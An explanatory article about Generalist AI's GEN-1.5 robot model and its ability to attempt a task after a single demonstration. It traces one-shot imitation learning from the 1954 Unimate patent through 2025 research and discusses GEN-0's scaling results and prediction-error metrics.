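# GEN-1.5: Generalist AI's robot model that learns a task from one demonstration

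## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what GEN-1.5 does

GEN-1.5 is a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can control robots on many different tasks. Generalist AI, a startup that develops AI software for robots, released it on August 19, 2026. Unusually, it can attempt a new task immediately after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. According to the release announcement, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model averaged 59% success over ten short tasks after one demonstration, and 83% after a very brief round of training on five minutes of data per task. The company says it did not explicitly train the model to learn from one demonstration, and the ability appears to have emerged from the model's general training.

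For most of the history of industrial robots, developers programmed each task by hand and revised the program after even minor changes. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) gives the example of a machine that packs merchandise and needs an update when its operator switches to larger boxes. Robots that run on neural networks need less custom code, but engineers usually still have to train the network further for each new task.

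### Policies and feedback

A robot needs a rule, called a policy, that turns what it senses into what it does next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which can be as simple as a lookup table. In GEN-1.5 the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in video, language, other sensor readings and proprioception (the robot's sense of where its own joints are), and outputs 100 movement commands for every second of motion.

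One task Generalist uses as an illustration is putting a marker into a cup. An engineer could record the arm's movements once and play them back, which works as long as the marker and cup are exactly where they were during the recording. This is open-loop control, because nothing that happens along the way affects the next movement. Under closed-loop control, the robot acts, senses the result and chooses its next action accordingly. Gammelli and colleagues show the difference with a simulated robot crossing a grid toward a goal. Both methods reach the goal in still air. When wind pushes the robot off its path, the fixed sequence of moves misses the goal, but the closed-loop policy has an action for every square of the grid and brings the robot back. In the marker task, a similar disturbance might be the marker rolling away from the robot's fingers.

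In practice, many recent policies combine the two. They use sensor readings to generate a short chunk of actions, which the robot then executes open-loop, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out. Feedback can correct only what the sensors detect. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a camera image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and whether the gripper is touching it uncertain. Sometimes the robot has to push the object slightly to find out.

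### Learning by predicting recorded actions

Nobody knows how to write a good closed-loop policy for handling zippers or jar lids, so researchers train one from examples. In imitation learning, people perform a task while equipment records the sensor data and the person's action at every moment. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, a network predicts an action from the sensor data, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to bring the prediction closer to the recorded action.

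"Closer" needs a definition, which the loss function supplies. When actions are continuous quantities such as distances and angles, a common choice is the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the collection of recordings, $o$ is what the sensors picked up at one moment, and $a$ is the action the person took at that moment. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the action it predicts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the recorded pairs. Suppose the person moved the gripper 5 mm right and 10 mm down, and the network predicts 8 mm right and 6 mm down. The prediction is off by 3 mm in one direction and 4 mm in the other, so the squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Training reduces the average of these squared errors. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same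 loss to teach a robot to drive among people.

The formula has no term for the cup or the marker. The goal of the task enters only through the actions people took, so a low loss does not guarantee that the robot will succeed. One reason is that minimizing squared error averages the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators reached around the left of the cup and half around the right, the prediction with the lowest error lies in the middle, and the arm knocks the cup over. Newer methods avoid this by learning a distribution of plausible actions and drawing one from it, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains.

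A harder problem is that errors can compound. The network trains on situations that the demonstrators got into, but at run time its own actions determine what it sees next. A small early error can bring the arm to a position that the demonstrators rarely visited, where another error is more likely, according to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that in unfavorable cases, the error over a whole run can be exponentially larger than the error on the demonstrations. One remedy is to let the learned policy run, see where it ends up, and collect corrective actions from there. Short tasks also give errors less time to build up, and Generalist describes the tasks it tested GEN-1.5 on as simple and short.

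During training, Generalist tracked next-action prediction error, which measures how far the model's predicted actions are from the recorded ones on data held out of training. This error kept falling, which is encouraging, but for the reasons above it can't replace counting how often a robot gets the marker into the cup.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and gradient steps

The training program lowers the loss in small moves. It takes a batch of recorded examples, computes the loss on them, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

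$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

One such update is a gradient step. The number $\eta$, called the learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

Foundation models go through this procedure in two stages. Pretraining comes first, takes by far the longest, and uses broad data that isn't specific to one task. When Generalist announced GEN-1.5, it had been pretraining the model for more than eight months on recordings of activity in homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, then continues training the pretrained weights on data from a particular task. Generalist says that earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task, and sometimes orders of magnitude more. The 83% figure it reports for GEN-1.5 comes from ten gradient steps of fine-tuning.

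### Teaching a task through the weights or through the context window

Suppose nobody has trained the robot to put a marker into a cup, and someone wants it to do so this afternoon.

With fine-tuning, a person demonstrates the task about fifty times, which produces about five minutes of data. An engineer runs gradient steps on the recordings to get new weights, $\theta'$. The robot then chooses its action at time $t$ as $a_t = \pi_{\theta'}(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the recent sensor data. It no longer needs the recordings, because their effect is in the weights.

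The alternative uses the context window, which is the recent input that the model can use when it chooses an action. In GEN-1.5 the window holds 30 seconds. The person puts the marker into the cup once, and an operator inserts the recording, including both sensor data and actions, into the window. Generalist calls this recording a physical prompt. If it lasts 12 seconds, 18 seconds remain for the rolling record of what the robot is sensing now. The robot acts according to $a_t = \pi_\theta(d, o_t)$, where $d$ is the demonstration and $\theta$ is the pretrained weights, unchanged.

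In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the context window, with no change to the model's weights. The term comes from language models, where GPT-3 made the ability famous in 2020. Generalist's announcement gives a text example alongside the marker and the cup. The prompt contains the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, its answer, and then the same question about *War and Peace*. The model continues with "Leo Tolstoy". It picks up the pattern from the one worked example, without any instruction to name authors.

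Any closed-loop policy changes its actions in response to new input while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning in GEN-1.5 extends this from input about where the cup is to input about what to do with it. This is a large extension, because the cup will probably be in a different place than in the recording, and the recording may show a person's hands holding a pair of grippers. Copying the recorded movements would drop the marker on the table instead of in the cup. The model has to infer the goal and then produce movements that reach it from the new starting position, correcting them along the way.

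The two routes also differ in whether the learning lasts. Once the demonstration leaves the context window, the model retains nothing from it, so someone has to supply the recording again the next time. Harvey (2026) makes this point in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, where he distinguishes GEN-1.5's one-shot ability from persistent learning. The advantage is that an operator can switch the robot to another task by swapping the recording, without a training run.

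It is debatable whether "learning" is the right word. Generalist compares both the prompt and the very brief fine-tuning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That seems apt, because a few seconds of recording cannot teach a network what a cup is or how fingers close around a thin cylinder. Most of the skill must already be in the pretrained weights, and the demonstration selects and adjusts it.

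### Why show a robot instead of telling it?

GEN-1.5 also accepts typed instructions, which are easier to produce than demonstrations but leave many details unspecified. "Put the marker in the cup" does not specify where to grip the marker, how firmly to hold it, which way the tip should point, or how to tilt it to clear the rim. A longer instruction could specify some of this, but few people could describe their own finger movements well enough to specify all of it. Generalist gives the example of fitting two Lego bricks together, which is far easier to show than to explain. In an earlier essay on what it calls physical commonsense, Generalist connects this difficulty to Michael Polanyi's 1966 idea of tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle or knead dough without being able to put that knowledge into words.

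Instructions can also leave out preferences. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to put away the groceries, which omits where the milk goes and how the owner likes the jars arranged. Paxton concludes that the ideal way to specify a task would be one demonstration on the same hardware, because it gives the exact movement at every instant.

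The recorded actions matter as well as the video, because force is hard to judge from video alone. The gripper's path includes how far the fingers closed and how far the hand pushed down, which is at least indirect evidence of how hard they pressed.

Paxton's argument is strong for how a task is done but weaker for its purpose. A single recording of a marker going into a cup fits several goals, such as putting this marker into this cup, putting any loose object into the nearest container, or moving whatever is on the right 20 centimeters to the left. A sentence can specify the goal more precisely than the recording. A model that works from one demonstration has to infer the goal using expectations about what people usually want, and those can come only from its earlier training.

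### The cost of data for every new task

Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but robots have no comparable supply of data. Web text and video do not record joint positions, the forces at the fingertips or the commands that produced a movement, so someone has had to make recordings for each new task. Making them has been the main expense, because it happens in real time with people present. A training run can continue overnight unattended, but a person has to perform the task for each recording, then take the marker out of the cup and put it back on the table before the next one. Having the robot practice by itself is also expensive. It requires time, equipment, energy and human supervision, according to Gao and colleagues, and a failed attempt may break something.

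The usual recording method, teleoperation, makes matters worse. A person steers the robot by remote control, and Generalist argues in an essay that delays, awkward controls and a poor sense of touch push the operator into slow, deliberate movements. A network that imitates such recordings also becomes slow and jerky. Speeding up the recordings does not fix this, because objects still fall at their normal speed when the robot moves faster. Generalist instead gives people lightweight handheld grippers, which let them work at close to natural speed and make the small corrections they would make with their own hands. The company has an interest in praising its own equipment, but its argument fits the problem of compounding errors, because recordings that include slips and recoveries cover more of the situations a robot may face.

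Better equipment makes each recording cheaper, and a better pretrained model reduces the number of recordings each task needs. GEN-1, the company's previous model, needed roughly one hour of robot-specific data to adapt to a new task, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Generalist AI unveils GEN-1*. Demonstrations in GEN-1.5's five-minute sets average about six seconds, so an hour would hold about 600 of them. GEN-1.5's ten-step fine-tuning uses around 50, and a physical prompt uses one. The eight months of pretraining are still necessary, but they are shared across every task that anyone later gives the model.

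Harvey suggests that the important number may therefore be the amount of new experience the model needs, rather than its 59% success rate. That view is reasonable for research but less convincing for someone who wants to put a robot to work. A robot that fails about four times in ten needs a person standing next to it, and that person's time is much of what the shorter demonstration was meant to save.

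## One-shot imitation from 1954 to 2025

Generalist traces the idea of teaching a robot a task with one demonstration back to teach-by-guiding, a method in the 1954 patent for Unimate, which later became the first industrial robot. It also traces the idea to the Copy Demo, which MIT researchers ran in 1970.

In teach-by-guiding, a person leads a robot arm through a task while the machine records the positions, then plays them back. This takes one demonstration and no programmer. But the playback is open-loop, so the robot cannot adjust if a part has moved a few centimeters since the demonstration.

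The Copy Demo started from a finished object instead of a motion. A program used a camera image of a small toy-block structure to work out how the blocks rested on one another, and a robot arm built a copy from spare blocks. The spare blocks could lie in new places, because the program located them before the arm reached for them. But programmers had written the vision and stacking routines by hand for plain blocks with flat faces, and the system could not generalize to a cup or a zipper. It also could not learn a new kind of movement, because it was shown only finished structures.

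### A network that takes a demonstration as input

Researchers usually trained a separate policy for each task, and learning one task did not speed up learning the next. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a single network on many tasks and gave it a demonstration as an extra input to specify the task.

The training examples came in pairs. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two demonstrations of the same task from different starting positions. The network receives all of $d$, plus one observation $o$ from $d'$, and has to predict the action $a$ that the demonstrator took at that moment in $d'$. With squared error as the loss, training solves

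$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(d,\,d')}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim d'}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(d,o)-a\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary behavior cloning except that the policy also takes $d$ as an input. Many tasks could start from the same table of blocks, so the network can predict the action well only if it infers the task from $d$.

Every task involved stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm. One task might be to put block A on B and C on D, and another to build a tower of four. To handle long demonstrations, the network discarded 95% of the time steps at random and used attention, which weights each part of an input by its relevance. In effect, the network found the moment in the demonstration that matched the current stage, then identified the block to pick up or the one to place it on.

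Duan and colleagues trained their network on 140 layouts and tested it on 43 others. On the new layouts, it succeeded 95% of the time when the task took two stacking moves, 66% when it took five and 18% when it took eight. The scripted program that produced the demonstrations succeeded 96%, 66% and 29% of the time on the same tasks, so the network roughly matched it up to about six moves. Most failures were handling errors, such as knocking a block off the table. On eight-move tasks, about 62% of attempts ended this way, and only 2.4% ended with the wrong layout.

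That is a good result for inferring a goal, but the setting was very restricted. The network received the exact coordinates of every block, so it never had to interpret a camera image. Training used 1,000 demonstrations for each of the 140 tasks. The network also ignored the actions in the demonstration it was given and used only the positions, so the demonstration could show which block went where and in what order, but not a new way to grip one.

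### Training the weights to adapt in one step

In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) instead updated the robot's network weights with one gradient step on a single demonstration before the robot attempted the task. One such step achieves very little in an ordinary network, so they used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, to find starting weights for which one step is enough.

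For each training task $i$, the procedure takes two demonstrations, $d_i$ and $d_i'$. An inner step adapts the weights to the first:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta;\,d_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the squared-error loss on task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the inner step. The outer loss then measures how well the adapted weights predict the actions in the demonstration that the inner step did not use:

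$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i';\,d_i') \;=\; \min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta;\,d_i);\;d_i'\big)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$, the weights before adaptation, according to how well $\theta_i'$, the weights after adaptation, perform. This means $\theta$ can perform badly on every task, as long as one adaptation step produces weights that perform well.

A toy case shows how meta-learning differs from ordinary training. Suppose a policy has two weights, $w$ and $u$, and outputs the position $wu$. The correct position is 1 in one task and −1 in another. When $w=0$, the output is 0 for any $u$, so the squared error is 1 on both tasks and ordinary training doesn't favor any value of $u$. One gradient step with $\alpha=0.1$ on the first task moves $w$ from 0 to $0.2u$ and leaves $u$ unchanged, so the new output is $0.2u^2$. This is only 0.2 if $u=1$, but exactly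 1 if $u=\sqrt5$, and a step on the second task from those same starting weights gives exactly −1. Meta-learning measures the error after the step, so it favors $u=\sqrt5$ over $u=1$.

The cost is a more complicated gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i';\,d_i') = \big(I-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta^2 L_i(\theta;\,d_i)\big)\,\nabla L_i(\theta_i';\,d_i')$$

The last factor is the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla_\theta^2 L_i$, accounts for how the inner step changes with the starting weights.

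Finn and colleagues tested this on a real robot using camera images. The robot already held an item and had to put it into the container shown in the demonstration, ignoring two other objects. After training on roughly 1,300 demonstrations with about 100 objects, it succeeded in 90% of 72 trials with new objects. A network that takes the demonstration as input succeeded in 25% with the same training data. This comparison is a little unfair to Duan and colleagues, whose approach relied on far more demonstrations.

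When the robot received only the video of the demonstration, without the arm's path or actions, success fell to 68%. In a simulated pushing task, the same change reduced success from 86% to 66%. Both results support recording actions along with the video, as Generalist does in its physical prompts.

The objects varied, but the task was always to place a held item, and the experimenters hand-programmed the gripper's final opening. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks varied little apart from the objects. Their method is still an important comparison for GEN-1.5, because Generalist reports that its model adapts in one to ten gradient steps without any inner and outer loop in training.

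### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

Both 2017 methods built one-shot learning into the training procedure. The turning point in language came when one-shot learning appeared without being built in. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights, to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then tested its in-context learning on a wide range of tasks.

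In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a version with a random symbol or space between the letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one, and 67% with 100. The training text is unlikely to have contained such an artificial puzzle, so most of the improvement must have come from the examples.

According to Generalist's announcement, GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy from one example and up to about 65% from around 100, across a broad suite of language tasks. Brown and colleagues plot an average over 42 benchmarks, though they caution against treating it as a rigorous measure. But Generalist's numbers closely match GPT-3's results on the symbol-removal puzzle, so they may describe that one toy task rather than a broad average. GPT-3's results also vary widely by task. Going from one example to many raised its accuracy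 from 68.0% to 71.2% on trivia questions and from 14.0% to 25.5% on four-digit addition, and it could almost never reverse the letters of a word. The similarity between GPT-3's 45% and GEN-1.5's 59% therefore means little.

The more useful finding for robotics was that the advantage of having examples over having none often grew with model size. This suggested that a large enough model, trained on broad enough data, might learn from demonstrations without being trained specifically to do so. Nobody had robot data on that scale, so researchers looked for ways to get in-context learning from much less data.

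### Robot recordings as prompts

In *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2024), Norman Di Palo and Edward Johns used an existing language model to generate robot motions. They converted each demonstration into a short list of 3D points from the camera view and a list of numbers describing the motion, then put several of these pairs in the model's prompt. Given a new list of points, the model generated a new motion, which the robot carried out. The method needed no robot training, but the model couldn't use any visual detail that the points left out.

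*In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model prompted with raw robot recordings, which is much closer to what GEN-1.5 does. The model, called the In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT), takes in camera images, the robot's position and its past actions, and predicts the next actions. Its context holds 512 time steps, or about 34 seconds at the rate the robot ran in the tests, which is slightly longer than GEN-1.5's window.

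Fu and colleagues trained the model to use that context by joining recordings of the same task into one long sequence, marking the beginning as the prompt, and computing the loss only on the actions after it. When they included the prompt's own actions in the loss, average success in the tests fell from 79% to 22.5%. Their explanation is that the model learned to ignore the prompt because it had to predict the prompt's actions without an earlier example.

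The choice of data mattered just as much. If a table holds only a marker and a cup, a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the demonstration. Fu and colleagues therefore recorded 1,098 trajectories in scenes where several tasks were possible. These covered 29 tasks built from six basic movements, or motion primitives: picking, pick-and-place, stacking, pushing, poking, and opening and closing drawers. A version trained only on about 2,000 trajectories from DROID, a public dataset in which many scenes allow just one task, made no progress on any test.

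The full model averaged 79.2% over 60 trials, with 65.0% on pick-and-place and 93.3% on poking. The pick-and-place score includes half credit for picking up the right object, so it overstates how often the robot finished the task. For comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two well-known robot models that took language instructions or goal images, and these averaged below 10%.

For ICRT, a "new task" meant only applying a familiar motion to a different object or combination of objects, such as putting a toy radish in a gray bowl. Fu and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how to generalize to motions missing from the training data. They also used one type of robot throughout. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026), a later controlled study, describes their setting as a single tabletop domain.

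### Practice on meaningless tasks in simulation

More varied training data would have required more recording, unless a computer could generate the data. Vosylius and Johns (2024) reasoned in *Instant Policy* that a model that infers the task from its context doesn't need to store useful tasks in its weights. It only needs practice at following demonstrations, so the tasks it practices on can be meaningless.

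Vosylius and Johns's simulator scatters objects from a library of 3D shapes, picks random points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. It then moves the objects and has the gripper visit the corresponding points again. This produces a set of "pseudo-demonstrations" of the same task, though the task has no purpose and the motions don't have to be physically possible. During training, the model receives all but one pseudo-demonstration from a set and predicts the actions in the one left out. The simulator generated the equivalent of about 700,000 trajectories.

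The model represents the demonstrations, the current scene and the possible next actions as one graph, whose connections encode relative positions. It chooses actions by diffusion, starting with random movements and correcting them over several passes until they fit the rest of the graph. It controls the robot in a closed loop.

After additional training on a few real demonstrations of five other tasks, the model succeeded in 88.75% of trials on 16 everyday tasks, such as hanging a cable and putting a kettle on a stove. It was given two demonstrations per task, with the same objects as in the tests. Generalizing to a differently shaped object was much harder. In a separate test on four tasks, the success rate was 40% with one demonstration and 90% with four, each using different objects. The robot never unplugged an unfamiliar charger after only one or two demonstrations. A single demonstration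 does not show which features of an object matter, and a model trained on meaningless tasks has little other knowledge that would help.

The model's input is also restricted to a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces of objects. Other software first separates the relevant objects from the background. The points have no color, so the model can't distinguish a red block from a blue one of the same shape. Vosylius and Johns limited their claims to short tasks without very tight tolerances or complicated contact.

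### A thousand tasks from a thousand recordings

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reported the broadest result before GEN-1.5, using a method that resembles teach-by-guiding with a camera added. The method divides each task into alignment, which brings the gripper to the right place relative to an object, and interaction, which manipulates the object. When plugging in a charger, for example, the robot can take any path to the socket, but the final push has to be precise.

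The system stores every demonstration and trains no new policy. Given a description such as "open the bottle", it finds the recordings of that skill and selects the one whose object most resembles the current object in shape and orientation. It estimates how the object has moved and turned since the recording, plans a path that puts the gripper in the corresponding position, and replays the recorded motion from there.

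Dreczkowski and colleagues recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, on a single robot, in 17 hours. The robot then attempted every task twice, among 5 to 20 distracting objects, and succeeded 78.25% of the time. It succeeded 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with objects it had no recording of. Many of the 1,000 tasks repeat a motion on a different object, but together they cover 534 combinations of motion and object category.

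In a smaller comparison by Dreczkowski and colleagues, this method did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the learned policies they tried did with 50. They still expected an ordinary policy trained on whole tasks to overtake it with enough data. Replay cannot blend two recordings, and adding a recording does not improve the others. A network trained on whole tasks can share patterns between them, and theirs improved with greater variety.

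As in 1954, the robot also cannot correct a replayed interaction once it begins. Success exceeded 80% on tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping and stirring. But inserting a plug requires millimeter accuracy, and folding cloth depends on how the fabric responds. If the software overlooked a kettle's spout, it could turn the gripper the wrong way round, and the robot would still carry out the rest of the motion.

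### What was still out of reach in 2025

| System | What it sensed | Demonstrations it drew on | Tasks in the tests | Could it correct itself during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Exact block coordinates | 140,000, scripted | Stacking blocks in simulation | Yes |
| Finn and colleagues, real robot | Camera images | About 1,300 | Placing a held item in a container | Yes |
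| Fu and colleagues | Camera images | 1,098, plus about 2,000 from DROID | Pick-and-place and poking | Yes |
| Vosylius and Johns | Point clouds without color | About 700,000, simulated, plus a few real ones | 16 short everyday tasks | Yes |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | A point cloud, before moving | 1,000, one per task | 1,000 single interactions | Not after replay began |

Generalist writes that most people still thought robots could not yet learn closed-loop skills from one or a few demonstrations over a broad range of tasks, without restrictions on objects, task types or sensing. Earlier results largely support this description, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. Dreczkowski and colleagues' system covered a broad range of tasks but did not correct its movements while performing them. ICRT did make corrections, and it worked from raw camera images, but it learned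 only a handful of motions. All five systems also used a single arm, so they could not hold a jar with one hand while twisting off the lid with the other.

By the end of 2025, one-shot imitation already worked across many tasks. The thousand-task system covered a hundred times as many tasks as the ten on which Generalist measured GEN-1.5's one-shot success, and its success rate of 78.25% was higher than GEN-1.5's 59%, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. But no one had shown a single policy that could watch an unfamiliar task once, work from ordinary camera images, and handle objects with both hands while correcting its own mistakes. Researchers had also designed each of these earlier systems specifically to learn from demonstrations, so it was still unclear whether the ability could arise from general pretraining on robot data, as it had from pretraining on text in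 GPT-3.

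## GEN-0, November 2025: scaling laws for robot training

Answering that question would take far more recorded physical activity than any earlier experiment had used. Generalist had been collecting it since 2024, when Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded the company. Florence and Zeng came from Google DeepMind, where Florence had helped create RT-2 and PaLM-E, early models that applied language and image training to robots, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Barry had worked on the four-legged robot Spot at Boston Dynamics. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion by June 2026.

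The founders bet on the quantity of data. In Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), Barry recalls that Florence and Zeng had known since about 2018 how to record manipulation without a robot, but nobody knew what to do with so many recordings. Language models then showed that a large network could make use of them. Generalist spent its first year almost entirely on collecting data. It ran robots that year only to check that they could learn from the recordings, to avoid collecting half a million hours of useless data.

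The company also trained its networks almost from scratch. Many robot foundation models start from a network already trained on text and images from the web. Generalist (2026) calls that training a "crutch" for a field that lacks robot data, and says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's weights from scratch. Barry told Automated that removing the other 1% had made an early model worse, and that the company had not repeated the test since. Physical Intelligence, a competitor, instead builds on one of Google's vision-language models because web data is plentiful and useful, as *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* explains.

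### Recording people at work

Generalist's recording device is a pair of pincers that a person wears and operates by hand. Mitchell (2026), in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*, traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface, a research project in which people did everyday tasks using handheld grippers with GoPro cameras attached. Generalist's pincers have one degree of freedom, so they only open and close. The company also builds the robot's gripper, so it can make the two devices similar.

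Filming bare hands would be cheaper, but the RAI Institute points out that a hand often hides the small object it is holding. Software also has to translate the hand's movements to a robot hand that usually has fewer joints. Having people use a gripper instead avoids most of this translation. An open-source device described by Hugging Face records video along with the gripper's position, its orientation and how wide it is open. Any robot arm with a matching gripper can then try to follow the same path. But people can record only what they can do with a gripper.

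Generalist tried several ways to find wearers. It mailed the devices out with instructions such as "do your laundry", brought people into its offices, and worked with partners that had large workforces. Some people now wear the device during their regular jobs for extra pay, and others are paid to wear it while doing whatever they like.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that by November 2025 the dataset held 270,000 hours of activity from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. That is about 31 years of continuous recording. The training system could process 6.85 years of it per day, so one pass through the dataset would take about four and a half days. For comparison, Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks had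 3,500 hours.

The contents of the 270,000 hours are not entirely clear. In the GEN-0 announcement, Generalist credits "data collection devices and robots" for its data operations. Five months later, Generalist wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot data, only recordings from devices worn by people. Both statements could be true if the robots recorded only data for post-training, which would fit Barry's account of the first year. This matters because a base model trained without robot data has never controlled a robot arm before post-training, so it has to learn to control the robot and do the new task at the same time.

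### Small models stopped improving

GEN-0 is a family of models of different sizes. Generalist has disclosed little about their design beyond a feature it calls Harmonic Reasoning, which processes sensing and acting as continuous streams, so neither has to pause for the other. This is useful because objects can keep moving while the network computes.

To test the effect of size, Generalist pretrained models with 1 billion, 6 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights). It tracked their next-action prediction error on a long task that it had kept out of the training data. The error of the 1-billion-parameter models soon leveled off, but the larger models kept improving, and the 7-billion-parameter model did best.

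Generalist calls the leveling off "ossification", a term from research on language models, where researchers had seen it in models with only about 10 million parameters. The company thinks physical skill needs a larger network than language does before more data becomes useful. It relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, take more computation than abstract reasoning.

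The results support the conclusion that a 1-billion-parameter model was too small for this dataset. Generalist goes further and describes a "phase transition", which its summary in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) places at 7 billion parameters. But it reported only three model sizes, two of them close together, so the change could be abrupt or gradual and could happen anywhere between 1 and 6 billion. It might also happen at a different size with another architecture or training method. Still, the experiment gives a plausible reason why earlier researchers, with smaller models and much less data, had not seen steady gains from pretraining.

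### The power law

For models that were large enough, Generalist found a regular relationship between the amount of pretraining data and the prediction error that remained after post-training. If the task data and the fine-tuning budget stay fixed, the error follows

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error on held-out data from the task, and $D$ is the number of action trajectories in the pretraining data. The constants $D_c$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to measurements. $D_c$ is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the error falls from there. Taking logarithms gives

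$$\log L = \alpha \log D_c - \alpha \log D$$

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a developer can measure the error at a few dataset sizes and extend the line to larger ones. Generalist did this to predict the error with 1 billion trajectories on a clothes-handling task, which included buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace.

The announcement gives no value for $\alpha$, so it is hard to judge how much improvement Generalist can expect from collecting more data. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and the error were 0.0040 at 10 million trajectories, each tenfold increase in data would multiply the error by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. The error would fall to about 0.0032 at 100 million trajectories and 0.0025 at 1 billion. Doubling the data would reduce the error by only about 7%, and at 10,000 hours a week, doubling 270,000 hours would take 27 weeks. Halving the error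 would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much data. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, halving the error would take only about ten times as much.

The formula also cannot hold forever. Its predicted error approaches zero as the data grows, but people fold and hang the same shirt in different ways, so no model can predict every recorded movement exactly, and the error must eventually level off above zero.

### Tests after post-training

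Generalist measured the prediction errors in an experiment on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. It fine-tuned models pretrained on different amounts of data, training each one on all 16 sets at once with language instructions. More pretraining reduced the error on every set. Different people had recorded the pretraining and post-training data in entirely different environments, so the improvement did not come from recordings that appeared in both.

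Generalist also ran blind A/B trials on real robots, in which evaluators compared two models without knowing which one was controlling the robot. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with all of the task data (more than 550 hours). The 99% is a peak, and GEN-0 averaged 64% when Generalist later compared it with GEN-1.

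These trials are the best evidence in the announcement that pretraining makes robots more capable, because they measure task completion. Pretraining reduced the task data GEN-0 needed, but it still needed hours of data and a training run, so it was far from learning a task from one demonstration.

### Does a lower prediction error mean a better robot?

The model-size experiment and the power law both use prediction error, not task success, as their measure. Computing prediction error takes far fewer resources than running a robot trial, but it may not capture every difference between two policies.

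In the earlier cup example, people reach around the cup on the left, at position −1, or on the right, at position 1. If one recording shows a reach to the right, a policy that always goes through the middle, at 0, has a squared error of 1 and hits the cup. A policy that goes left half the time and right half the time has a higher average squared error, (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but always avoids the cup.

Generalist therefore also used reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence (reverse KL), which compares the policy's whole distribution of actions with the recorded action. The estimate draws $M$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_M$ from the policy and averages a log-ratio over them:

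$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{q(a_i)}{p(a_i)}$$

where $p$ is a bell curve of variance 1 around the recorded action, and $q$ is the average of such curves around the policy's own samples. A sample far from the recording has a small $p$, which raises the score, while a policy whose samples are spread out has a smaller $q$, which lowers it. In the cup example, the policy that hits the cup scores 0.50 and the one that avoids it scores about 0.43, so reverse KL ranks them correctly and squared error does not.

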